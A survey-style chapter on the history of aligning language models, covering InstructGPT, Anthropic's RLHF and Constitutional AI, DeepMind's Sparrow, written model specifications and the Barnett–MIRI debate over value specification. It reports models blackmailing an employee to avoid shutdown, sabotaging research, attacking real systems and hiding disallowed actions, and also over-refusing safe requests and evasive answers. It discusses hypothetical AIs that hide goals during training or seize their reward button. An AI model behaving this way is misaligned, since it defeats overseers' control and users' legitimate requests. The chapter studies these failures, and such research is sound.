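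Later work found other drawbacks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that refuse safe requests because they resemble dangerous ones, and treats the alignment tax as something to reduce by careful tuning. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports losses on some tasks but not others under a newer training method. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies the term to aligned models' tendency to give more uniform answers.

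### A small cost, and untrained languages

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) The imitation-trained model took another 4.9, which brings the total to 1.8%. These figures exclude labelers' pay and trial runs, though Ouyang and colleagues said the whole project cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as having "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had, because that little computation could not teach it much that was new.

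InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training. At least 96% of the training prompts were in English, and few involved code. In one test, both models received a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3.

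This mattered because people can't supervise a model on every task. If a model learns from English examples to do what it is asked in any language, labelers only need to cover a sample of tasks. However, the evidence was thin, because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. When asked in Swedish for the same frog story, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English, and its explanation of a piece of code wasn't quite right.

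The French and code examples are also easier than the problem that motivates scalable oversight, which is supervising models on tasks that no human can evaluate. Labelers generally skipped tasks that they lacked the skills to judge, but any French speaker or programmer could check the results. The flawed code explanation also suggests that a model's habit of attempting what it is asked can carry over to new tasks even when its accuracy does not.

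### One label per comparison

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as the researchers in the summarization project. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each, which makes the 27% disagreement hard to interpret.

Suppose all labelers share a standard but each makes a mistake 16% of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of labelers like one kind of answer and 16% like another. Two random labelers again agree 73% of the time. Collecting several labels per comparison and taking the majority would usually recover the shared standard in the first case, but in the second it would just select the larger group's preference. When each comparison has one label and the engineers pool all the data,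 the two cases look the same.

The researchers checked whether the reward model depended on particular people by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward model predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers it had trained on. This suggests the model didn't depend heavily on individual quirks, but the test wouldn't detect the two camps in the example if each of the five groups contained members of both.

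A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The second group had not taken the screening test, but its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did.

Some errors probably came from the researchers' instructions. When a prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility," or admitting uncertainty. If so, the labelers were following instructions, and more careful labelers would have made the problem worse.

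### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'." That group was mostly the labelers and the researchers who instructed them. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

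Customers also influenced the model, because it was trained on their requests. For most of the project they came from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees, so they weren't typical of the people who might use such a model. Customers also don't always want what their own users want. For example, a company might prefer a chatbot that keeps people online longer.

The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right ones to ask. They thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also questioned whether the average preference is always the right target. They wrote that when a text mainly affects a minority group, it may be better to give that group's labelers more weight.

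Later studies examined reward models directly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) had seven publicly available models score every possible answer to 493 opinion-survey questions, then compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. When the groups were ranked by closeness to each model, the rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The method may explain part of this, because Yang converted each model's scores into a spread of opinion, and a model with only mild preferences will look closer to any group whose members disagree. Prompting the models to favor a particular group's views didn't remove the biases.

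Such leanings are hard to trace to the labelers because developers seldom publish who they were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that little is known about the people behind most of the datasets. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about their labelers.

### From "preferred" to "aligned"

Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but their main measure was which answers labelers preferred. This measure fits helpfulness best, but even there the labelers had to guess what the customer wanted, because they hadn't written the requests and couldn't see what the answers were for. They marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of the test prompts. The comparisons also showed only whether a model was better than the alternative, and GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it often ignored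 the request.

Honesty is harder to judge. The researchers couldn't tell what the model "believed," so they measured whether its statements were true. Labelers can reward truth only when they know it or can look it up. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and cited unnamed experts who thought it might help the brain. The researchers blamed a shortage of trick questions in the training data. But a confident, well-organized answer like this could easily persuade a labeler if the topic were less absurd.

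The case for harmlessness is weakest. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truth and safety during training, but to put truth and safety first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT also won by this stricter standard, but few customers had asked for anything dangerous. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed similar questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues thought this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

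The preference results therefore support a narrower claim, that InstructGPT did what people asked much more often than GPT-3 on ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers. This was a real advance on a problem that had looked very hard, and labelers who had no part in the training also preferred InstructGPT's answers. The results are not evidence about answers that labelers couldn't check, or about how a model more capable than its judges would behave. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work didn't directly address the second question.

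### ChatGPT and later training

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its online service in January 2022, but the versions it sold used a slightly different method from the paper's. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes a Scale AI post that explains the difference for two later models. According to the post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model's own highly rated answers, and used full RLHF only for its successor, text-davinci-003.

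ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same week as text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) said in the launch announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with conversations added to the data. Trainers wrote both sides of these conversations and later ranked alternative replies. The announcement also said the model was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, which were hard to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth."

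Developers have since changed both the algorithm and the sources of feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists direct preference optimization (DPO) alongside RLHF as a standard method. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF's ideal result is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), and solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the reward model's loss, where the constant cancels because only differences between scores count. This makes training simpler, but the result still depends just as much on the judges' choices.

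For tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics, developers now also use reinforcement learning with rewards based on checking the answer. Written rules play a larger part too. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's report published with that model, says reasoning helps the company's models follow its policies. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from its initial training text to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. Developers still use human judges. OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among that model's training data, and the 2025 survey of reinforcement learning still calls RLHF the "gold standard" for subjective qualities.

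## Anthropic's assistant and the return of written principles, 2021 to 2026

The InstructGPT paper's definition of alignment, "helpful, honest and harmless," came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and that December Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed the three words as a working definition of an aligned AI in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They liked the words for being simple and memorable, but admitted that the words are also ambiguous and partly subjective.

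"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) describes a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task, asks for missing details, and steers people away from bad plans, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one refuses to help build a bomb, though people and cultures differ on what else counts as harm.

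The three goals can conflict. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked for it, but Askell and colleagues thought such conflicts were superficial, because all three goals could be understood as serving that person's interests. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve, since an assistant that helps one person build a bomb endangers others. Askell and colleagues left open whose interests should count and how to combine them, and wrote that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

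Anthropic's first assistant relied on examples more than on definitions. It was an ordinary language model with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 made-up conversations, which two researchers had written without much planning. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behavior anyway. Presumably it had learned from its training text how a polite assistant acts.

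### Leaving the definitions to crowdworkers

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes an assistant they trained with RLHF. They wanted to test the training method rather than prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, interpret the words as they saw fit, though they told them that lying isn't helpful.

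The researchers collected separate data for the two goals. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any task involving text, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the better one. For harmlessness, they tried to trick the model into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the reply they picked.

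| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act like the prompted assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model choosing the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's reward model, which it calls a preference model, works like those in the earlier projects. The researchers mostly reported results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 1 between two reward-model scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points. When they trained a reward model only on helpfulness, its predicted percentages closely matched how often workers chose each reply. But reward models became less reliable at high scores, because the data contained few excellent replies.

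The weekly updates were meant to fix this. As in OpenAI's summarization project, the researchers repeatedly added comparisons of the newest models' replies to the data and retrained. The judgments got harder as the replies improved. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on replies from the original model, but 67% of the time on those from the RLHF models. To test whether the fresh data helped, the researchers trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one on only the original data and the other on an even mix of all three sources. Workers preferred the assistant trained on the mix.

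The KL penalty had almost no effect. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so it usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary, but they did find overoptimization. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train the language model and the other as a check. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores.

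Unlike InstructGPT, the larger assistants showed no "alignment tax", a drop in performance on standard tests caused by alignment training. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, they scored higher than the original models when the tests included no worked examples, and about the same when they did. Smaller assistants scored lower than the original models.

### What 63% agreement meant

The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. In OpenAI's summarization project, the figure was at least 73%. Of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data, Anthropic's researchers kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They had not selected workers for agreement with their own judgments.

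Some of the disagreement was probably noise. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned only from the workers, which can happen when individual mistakes cancel out in training. It also chose correctly in 86% of a set of test comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, while a Google team reported an average of 75% for people.

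Biases that workers shared would not cancel out. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. On the test comparisons, the reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, on how US presidential elections work, the higher-scoring answer gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538.

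### Evasive answers

Helpfulness and harmlessness were conflicting goals for the reward models. The most helpful reply to a would-be bank robber, for example, is usually the most harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and the reverse was also true. Models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both, and larger ones did so more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

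Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A model can get a high harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that," which only requires it to recognize a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator," explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. Their data had few examples of this because workers kept steering the conversations toward the worse reply. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

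In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), by another Anthropic team under the same lead author, attributed the assistant's evasiveness to what the workers had rewarded. Their instructions had asked only about harm, and refusing to answer does no harm. More careful workers would not have helped, because the standard itself was incomplete. By the end of 2022, two projects had tried to improve on one-word standards by writing more detailed ones.

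### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions. They divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Human raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they succeeded.

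The engineers used these records to train a reward model that estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Other reward models predicted which replies people preferred overall. For reinforcement learning, the engineers put the preference score and the average score across the rules on a common scale, and Sparrow's reward was mainly their sum.

When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. To find out whether specific rules made judging easier, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an untuned version of the chatbot. Two people rated each conversation against the specific harm rules and a general rule that forbade harmful statements. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether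 it had broken the general rule.

Reward models also learned more from specific rules. When comparing a conversation that broke a rule with one that didn't, a reward model given the rules identified the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only on whether conversations were safe. With half the training data, the model given the rules still reached 81%. Rules also directed people's attention. Raters looking for harm in general seldom tried to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though their instructions listed it as an example. Developers now apply a similar idea when they use rubrics, or lists of criteria, as rewards.

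But a list of rules can leave harms out. When people probed Sparrow for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. Training also did not reduce violations of five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons: to protect raters' well-being, they had collected less data on these rules; Sparrow could find convincing web pages to support bad answers; and many of the people choosing the better reply had never done the rule task.

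Some faults don't show up in any single conversation. A chatbot can obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a test of gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no leaning and 1 means always favoring the stereotype.

### How Constitutional AI works

Sparrow still needed people to decide whether it had broken a rule. Constitutional AI used a language model instead for all judgments about harm. The "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain English, with some worked examples. Bai and colleagues chose the word partly to emphasize that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles, even if they never state them.

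In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers. The engineers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which complied with almost any request. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The engineers then instruct the model in writing to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Next they instruct it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking the wifi and mentions the legal risk.

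The engineers did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The engineers then trained a fresh language model on the roughly 731,000 revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage is RLHF with a language model, instead of people, judging harm. The newly trained model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. Another language model reads the conversation, both replies and a principle drawn from a second set of 16, then chooses one reply. Under one principle, it must choose the less harmful reply, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The engineers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and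 used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

The AI judge's labels are probabilities, not simple choices. If it gives reply A a probability p, and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, then training minimizes

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, so the reward model learns a gap of Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 60% produces a gap of about 0.4, and a probability of 99% produces a gap of about 4.6. These large gaps became a problem when the researchers had the judge reason step by step before answering. By the end of its reasoning, the judge had usually settled on one reply, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing every probability to between 40% and 60%.

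### What the written principles achieved

Crowdworkers found the new assistants less harmful than RLHF assistants that were about equally helpful, and the new ones were almost never evasive. When the largest AI judges reasoned step by step first, their accuracy on 438 test comparisons approached that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

However, these results don't show that an AI judge is better than a human one, because the instructions had changed too. In the final test, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that explained the problem over replies that dodged it. But the RLHF assistant had learned from older labels, which rewarded dodging. A fairer comparison would have included an assistant trained on human labels collected under the new instructions.

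With too much training, the method produced assistants that were harsh toward users or added stock phrases such as "you are valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory replies seemed to help, and was much quicker than collecting new human labels. Many of the model's criticisms of its own replies were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism and going straight to the revision worked about as well.

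People still wrote the principles and the worked examples, and made all the judgments about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues admitted that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and thought a wider group should redo them.

Companies have since written much longer documents. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, describing how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and much of it explains the reasons for its guidance. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct that emphasizes human control and is meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, presented it as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct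 To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

### Specifying values or instructing a judge

These documents can be read as a return to value specification, this time in ordinary language, or as something closer to a handbook for a new employee, who already knows what "polite" and "dangerous" mean and needs to learn what this employer wants.

The handbook view better explains why such short texts work. Unlike Bostrom's programmer, Anthropic didn't have to define its terms. Its 16 principles use words like "ethical" and "harmful" without explanation, so they would be useless to a machine that didn't already have a good idea of what those words mean. The number of principles also made no clear difference to how harmless the revised replies were, although using more should have helped if the principles had been supplying most of the content.

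But a judge can understand the words and still not know which response to prefer. The crowdworkers of 2022 knew what "harmful" meant, but they trained an evasive assistant because nobody had told them that explaining a refusal was better than dodging the question. A judge who understands both a user and the people the user might hurt still needs to know whose interests come first. Someone has to specify these choices, and can get them wrong in the way Yudkowsky and Soares described. These mistakes are easier to fix than a bad wish to the Outcome Pump, whose owner had only one, because Anthropic could rewrite a sentence and train the model again.

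The documents specify values to some extent, but much less than the early writers thought a machine would need, and the AI judge supplies the rest. This makes the documents less transparent than they look, because two companies could use the same text with different judges and get assistants that behave differently. The documents are still easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read and summarize.

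### Getting a model to act on its principles

A model can understand a principle and still not follow it. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they worked as agents that could use software tools. Some of them blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. One model wrote in its reasoning that using the man's affair against him "could be considered blackmail," but it went ahead after arguing that the stakes were high and that being decommissioned would stop it from pursuing its goal.

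In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried to fix it. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. In these dilemmas, the model therefore seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma was not named Claude.

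They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Set sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
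| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising *people* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of good behavior closely resembled the test but helped surprisingly little. Most of the improvement came from including the reasons. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. Breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, misbehavior was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

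The advice examples are also better evidence that the model had learned something general. The model trained to give advice improved on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Models trained on dilemmas like those in the test did not, and may have learned only how to behave in that kind of test.

Human feedback also had a weakness here. When Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from RLHF to select good training examples, the results were worse than when they used a language model with written instructions. They thought the reward model was poor at identifying good behavior in this setting.

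In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models sometimes gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents. The researchers also warned that they had tested only a limited set of situations, and that these methods can't replace good rewards in the rest of training.

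Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over to very different situations, but apparently this is not yet the usual result. Checking whether it has carried over is also becoming harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and a judge who sees only the answer may not be able to tell why the model gave it.

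## The dispute over what GPT-4 showed about value specification

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and people soon noticed that it gave sensible answers about cases like Yudkowsky's burning building. Some concluded that the old worries about badly worded wishes had been mistaken. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later joined the company Mechanize, made a more careful argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*:

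1. Writers at MIRI said it would be hard to specify an explicit function whose judgments of outcomes match those of ordinary people.
2. People can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good or bad, and it answers about as well as an ordinary person.
3. So this part of alignment has proved easier than MIRI expected.

Barnett uses "function" to mean something that takes an outcome and returns a verdict people can read and use. A machine that understood human values might not provide such a function, since it could lie or keep quiet. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett suggested that engineers could in principle use a later model's verdicts as another machine's objective. He thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to a solution about as good as human judgment, though he didn't think the problem was completely solved.

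Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected machines to misunderstand people. He disclaimed the second claim at the top of the essay, but Yudkowsky's first reply still mostly rebutted it, and Barnett answered that the reply seemed aimed at a "stock character."

### What MIRI had said

MIRI's own writing supports Barnett's first premise fairly well. Soares opened his 2015 report by warning that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor." He also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." Barnett suspected that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerously capable, too late to use that skill to align them.

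Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He read the "no easy task" passage as describing something harder, which was finding the part of an AI that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's own goals. He also pointed to a fable from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, in which programmers build an AI to produce smiles. The AI speaks fluent English and asks whether it may inject people with heroin. Later it understands people well enough to work out that the programmers would dislike its new plan, but its goal is still to produce smiles, so it keeps its behavior reassuring.

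Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, and that MIRI's use of "value specification" had been needlessly confusing. In 2014 MIRI had settled on the term for whatever would remain of alignment once people could get an AI to reliably maximize something simple, such as diamonds. It considered that remainder a "smallish but nontrivial part" of alignment.

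The fable shows that MIRI's imagined machines often understood people well. It doesn't settle whether designers would have a usable function before such machines arrived, and Barnett's reading seems right on that narrower point. But the same evidence limits how much his conclusion matters. Soares recalled estimating that being able to aim an AI at any chosen target was at least 80% of the problem, which leaves at most 20% for choosing the target.

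### Getting a goal into the machine

Yudkowsky describes the burning-building story as being about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. In a later comment, he guessed that this length was a few tens of thousands of bits, or yes-or-no answers. He had always expected a superintelligence to acquire this information in its beliefs by learning to predict people. He worried about how designers would get it into the machine's preferences, because he thought nobody knew how to put anything there reliably. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work at all.

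Barnett replied that with a working function, designers would only have to get a short reference to it into a machine's preferences, instead of 13,333 bits. Another participant summarized this as a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Bensinger objected that a line telling the machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system making it. But access to good advice still doesn't make a machine want to follow it.

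Making a decent goal easier to describe may not make training much more likely to produce it if bad goals become easier to describe too. Suppose a decent goal takes 13,333 bits to describe from scratch and a worse one takes 13,323. A machine that understands the world well already has most of the concepts, so pointing to the goals might take only 40 and 30 bits. The gap is still 10 bits, so if training favors simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, the worse goal keeps the same advantage of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Nobody knows whether real training favors simplicity this strongly, so the example is a reason for caution, not an estimate.

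In a later exchange, collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky granted that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he thought they would still be too hard because nobody could make an AI pursue a chosen target. He also denied that engineers can connect a function "directly" to an AI. He argued that something physical has to deliver the function's verdict, such as a person pressing a button, and that a capable AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

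Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control and judge a machine's work accurately, partly because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and partly because simpler AI tools could help them. His optimism therefore depends on the judges. A function that evaluates outcomes well from honest descriptions is less useful if the supervised machine can influence those descriptions.

The two sides also disagreed about whether training corrects bad goals as reliably as it corrects bad beliefs. A defender of MIRI's view argued that a machine with false beliefs makes mistakes in many areas, while a machine with the wrong preferences can still be excellent at economics or astrophysics. A critic replied that trainers can penalize bad conduct just as they penalize bad predictions, and that if half the training examples reward decent behavior, the machine should learn to behave decently.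 The defender answered that a machine with some unrelated goal might behave just as well during training, and get the same score, because it expects good behavior to help it reach that goal later.

Training on behavior does have that limit, since graders can reward only what they observe. But that answer doesn't show that the machine with the hidden goal is the more likely result, and good behavior is at least some evidence about what training produced.

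### When "pretty good" is not good enough

Soares raised a different objection, which applies even if engineers can give an AI any goal they like. He agreed that GPT-4 could handle ordinary dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He thought the hard part of value specification was finding a concept that stays good when a powerful machine optimizes for it. In his view, "extraordinary amounts of optimization" toward GPT-4's concept of morality would not produce a good future.

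The amount of optimization affects how much harm a function's errors can do. Imagine a function that judges 999,999 out of a million plans correctly but gives the highest score to one terrible plan. Someone who uses it to judge ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering the terrible one. A machine that scores all million plans and carries out the one with the highest score will choose the terrible plan every time, even though the function is still 99.9999% accurate. The same thing happened on a small scale in OpenAI's summarization project, where reward models that worked well under mild optimization favored summaries that people disliked when optimization was stronger.

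How much this threatens Barnett's conclusion depends on how the machine uses the function. An assistant that writes a few replies and uses GPT-4 to evaluate them is like the person with ten plans. Connecting the function to a powerful maximizer, as Barnett suggests, is much closer to the million-plan case.

One commenter proposed that the disagreement was entirely about how good the function must be. Bensinger didn't think so. He expected that making a superintelligence accept correction would take far fewer bits than making it behave like a trustworthy person, and fewer still than giving it ideal values. But he thought even accepting correction would take a lot of information, and that training for competence works against it. He also thought people can't supply good examples for some of the most important cases, because they can't safely let a superintelligence destroy the world in order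 to label that outcome as wrong.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with rather alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike its training. He was more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shared their alarm at the idea of trusting such an AI to turn down chances to take control once it was smarter than people.

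### Two meanings of "human values"

Some of the argument persisted because "human values" can mean two things. Barnett meant the judgments ordinary people make about outcomes described to them. Soares often meant what people would endorse after much more knowledge and reflection. Yudkowsky calls one version of this idea coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A nineteenth-century factory owner, for example, might have approved of child labor when asked, but rejected it after learning more about its effects and thinking it over. A function that matched his initial judgment would approve of child labor too.

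If the term means ordinary judgments, Barnett's argument mostly succeeds. MIRI did say that putting such judgments into a usable form would be hard, though it considered this a fairly small part of alignment. Barnett's claim that GPT-4 judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person is also plausible, at least for outcomes described in text. But it is a rough estimate, because he relied on everyday experience with the model rather than a measured comparison with people.

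If it means idealized values, the first premise is even easier to accept, because MIRI clearly considered them hard to specify. But the second premise is no longer supported, because good answers to ordinary dilemmas don't show what people would conclude after long reflection, and there are no known correct answers to check against. Soares said that even ordinary people can't directly state what is worth optimizing for, though sufficiently careful people might be able to specify it indirectly, for example by describing a process of reflection. He warned that small errors in how a model understands human reflection could grow into large errors about what people would finally want.

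The argument therefore works only if both premises use the ordinary meaning. Citing GPT-4's everyday good sense to rebut MIRI's warnings about idealized values switches from one meaning to another.

But MIRI's side can't rely only on idealized values, because its best-known examples don't require them. Anyone can see that a flooded workshop is bad. As Barnett pointed out, Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means getting an AI that won't kill everyone, not one that matches exact human values. Bensinger said he would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for scanning and emulating human brains, accepted correction throughout, and then shut itself down. For goals like these, ordinary judgments can describe much of what counts as success, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the machine would pursue it.

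Barnett tried to find out what evidence would change his opponents' minds. He asked Soares to name a moral judgment that people could make but models would still be unable to make by 2028. Soares offered a test in which engineers train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like CEV, but he admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about. Barnett later asked Yudkowsky whether it would count against his theory if a model could do remote jobs and pursue goals for months, yet still followed instructions as intended and let people shut it off.

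Such questions matter because a theory is hard to test in time if all its predictions concern machines more capable than today's. By November 2025 this had become a central complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued against Yudkowsky and Soares, who had recently published a book, and wrote that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer. All three work at Mechanize, and they began by noting that people accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

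### Why a little feedback was enough

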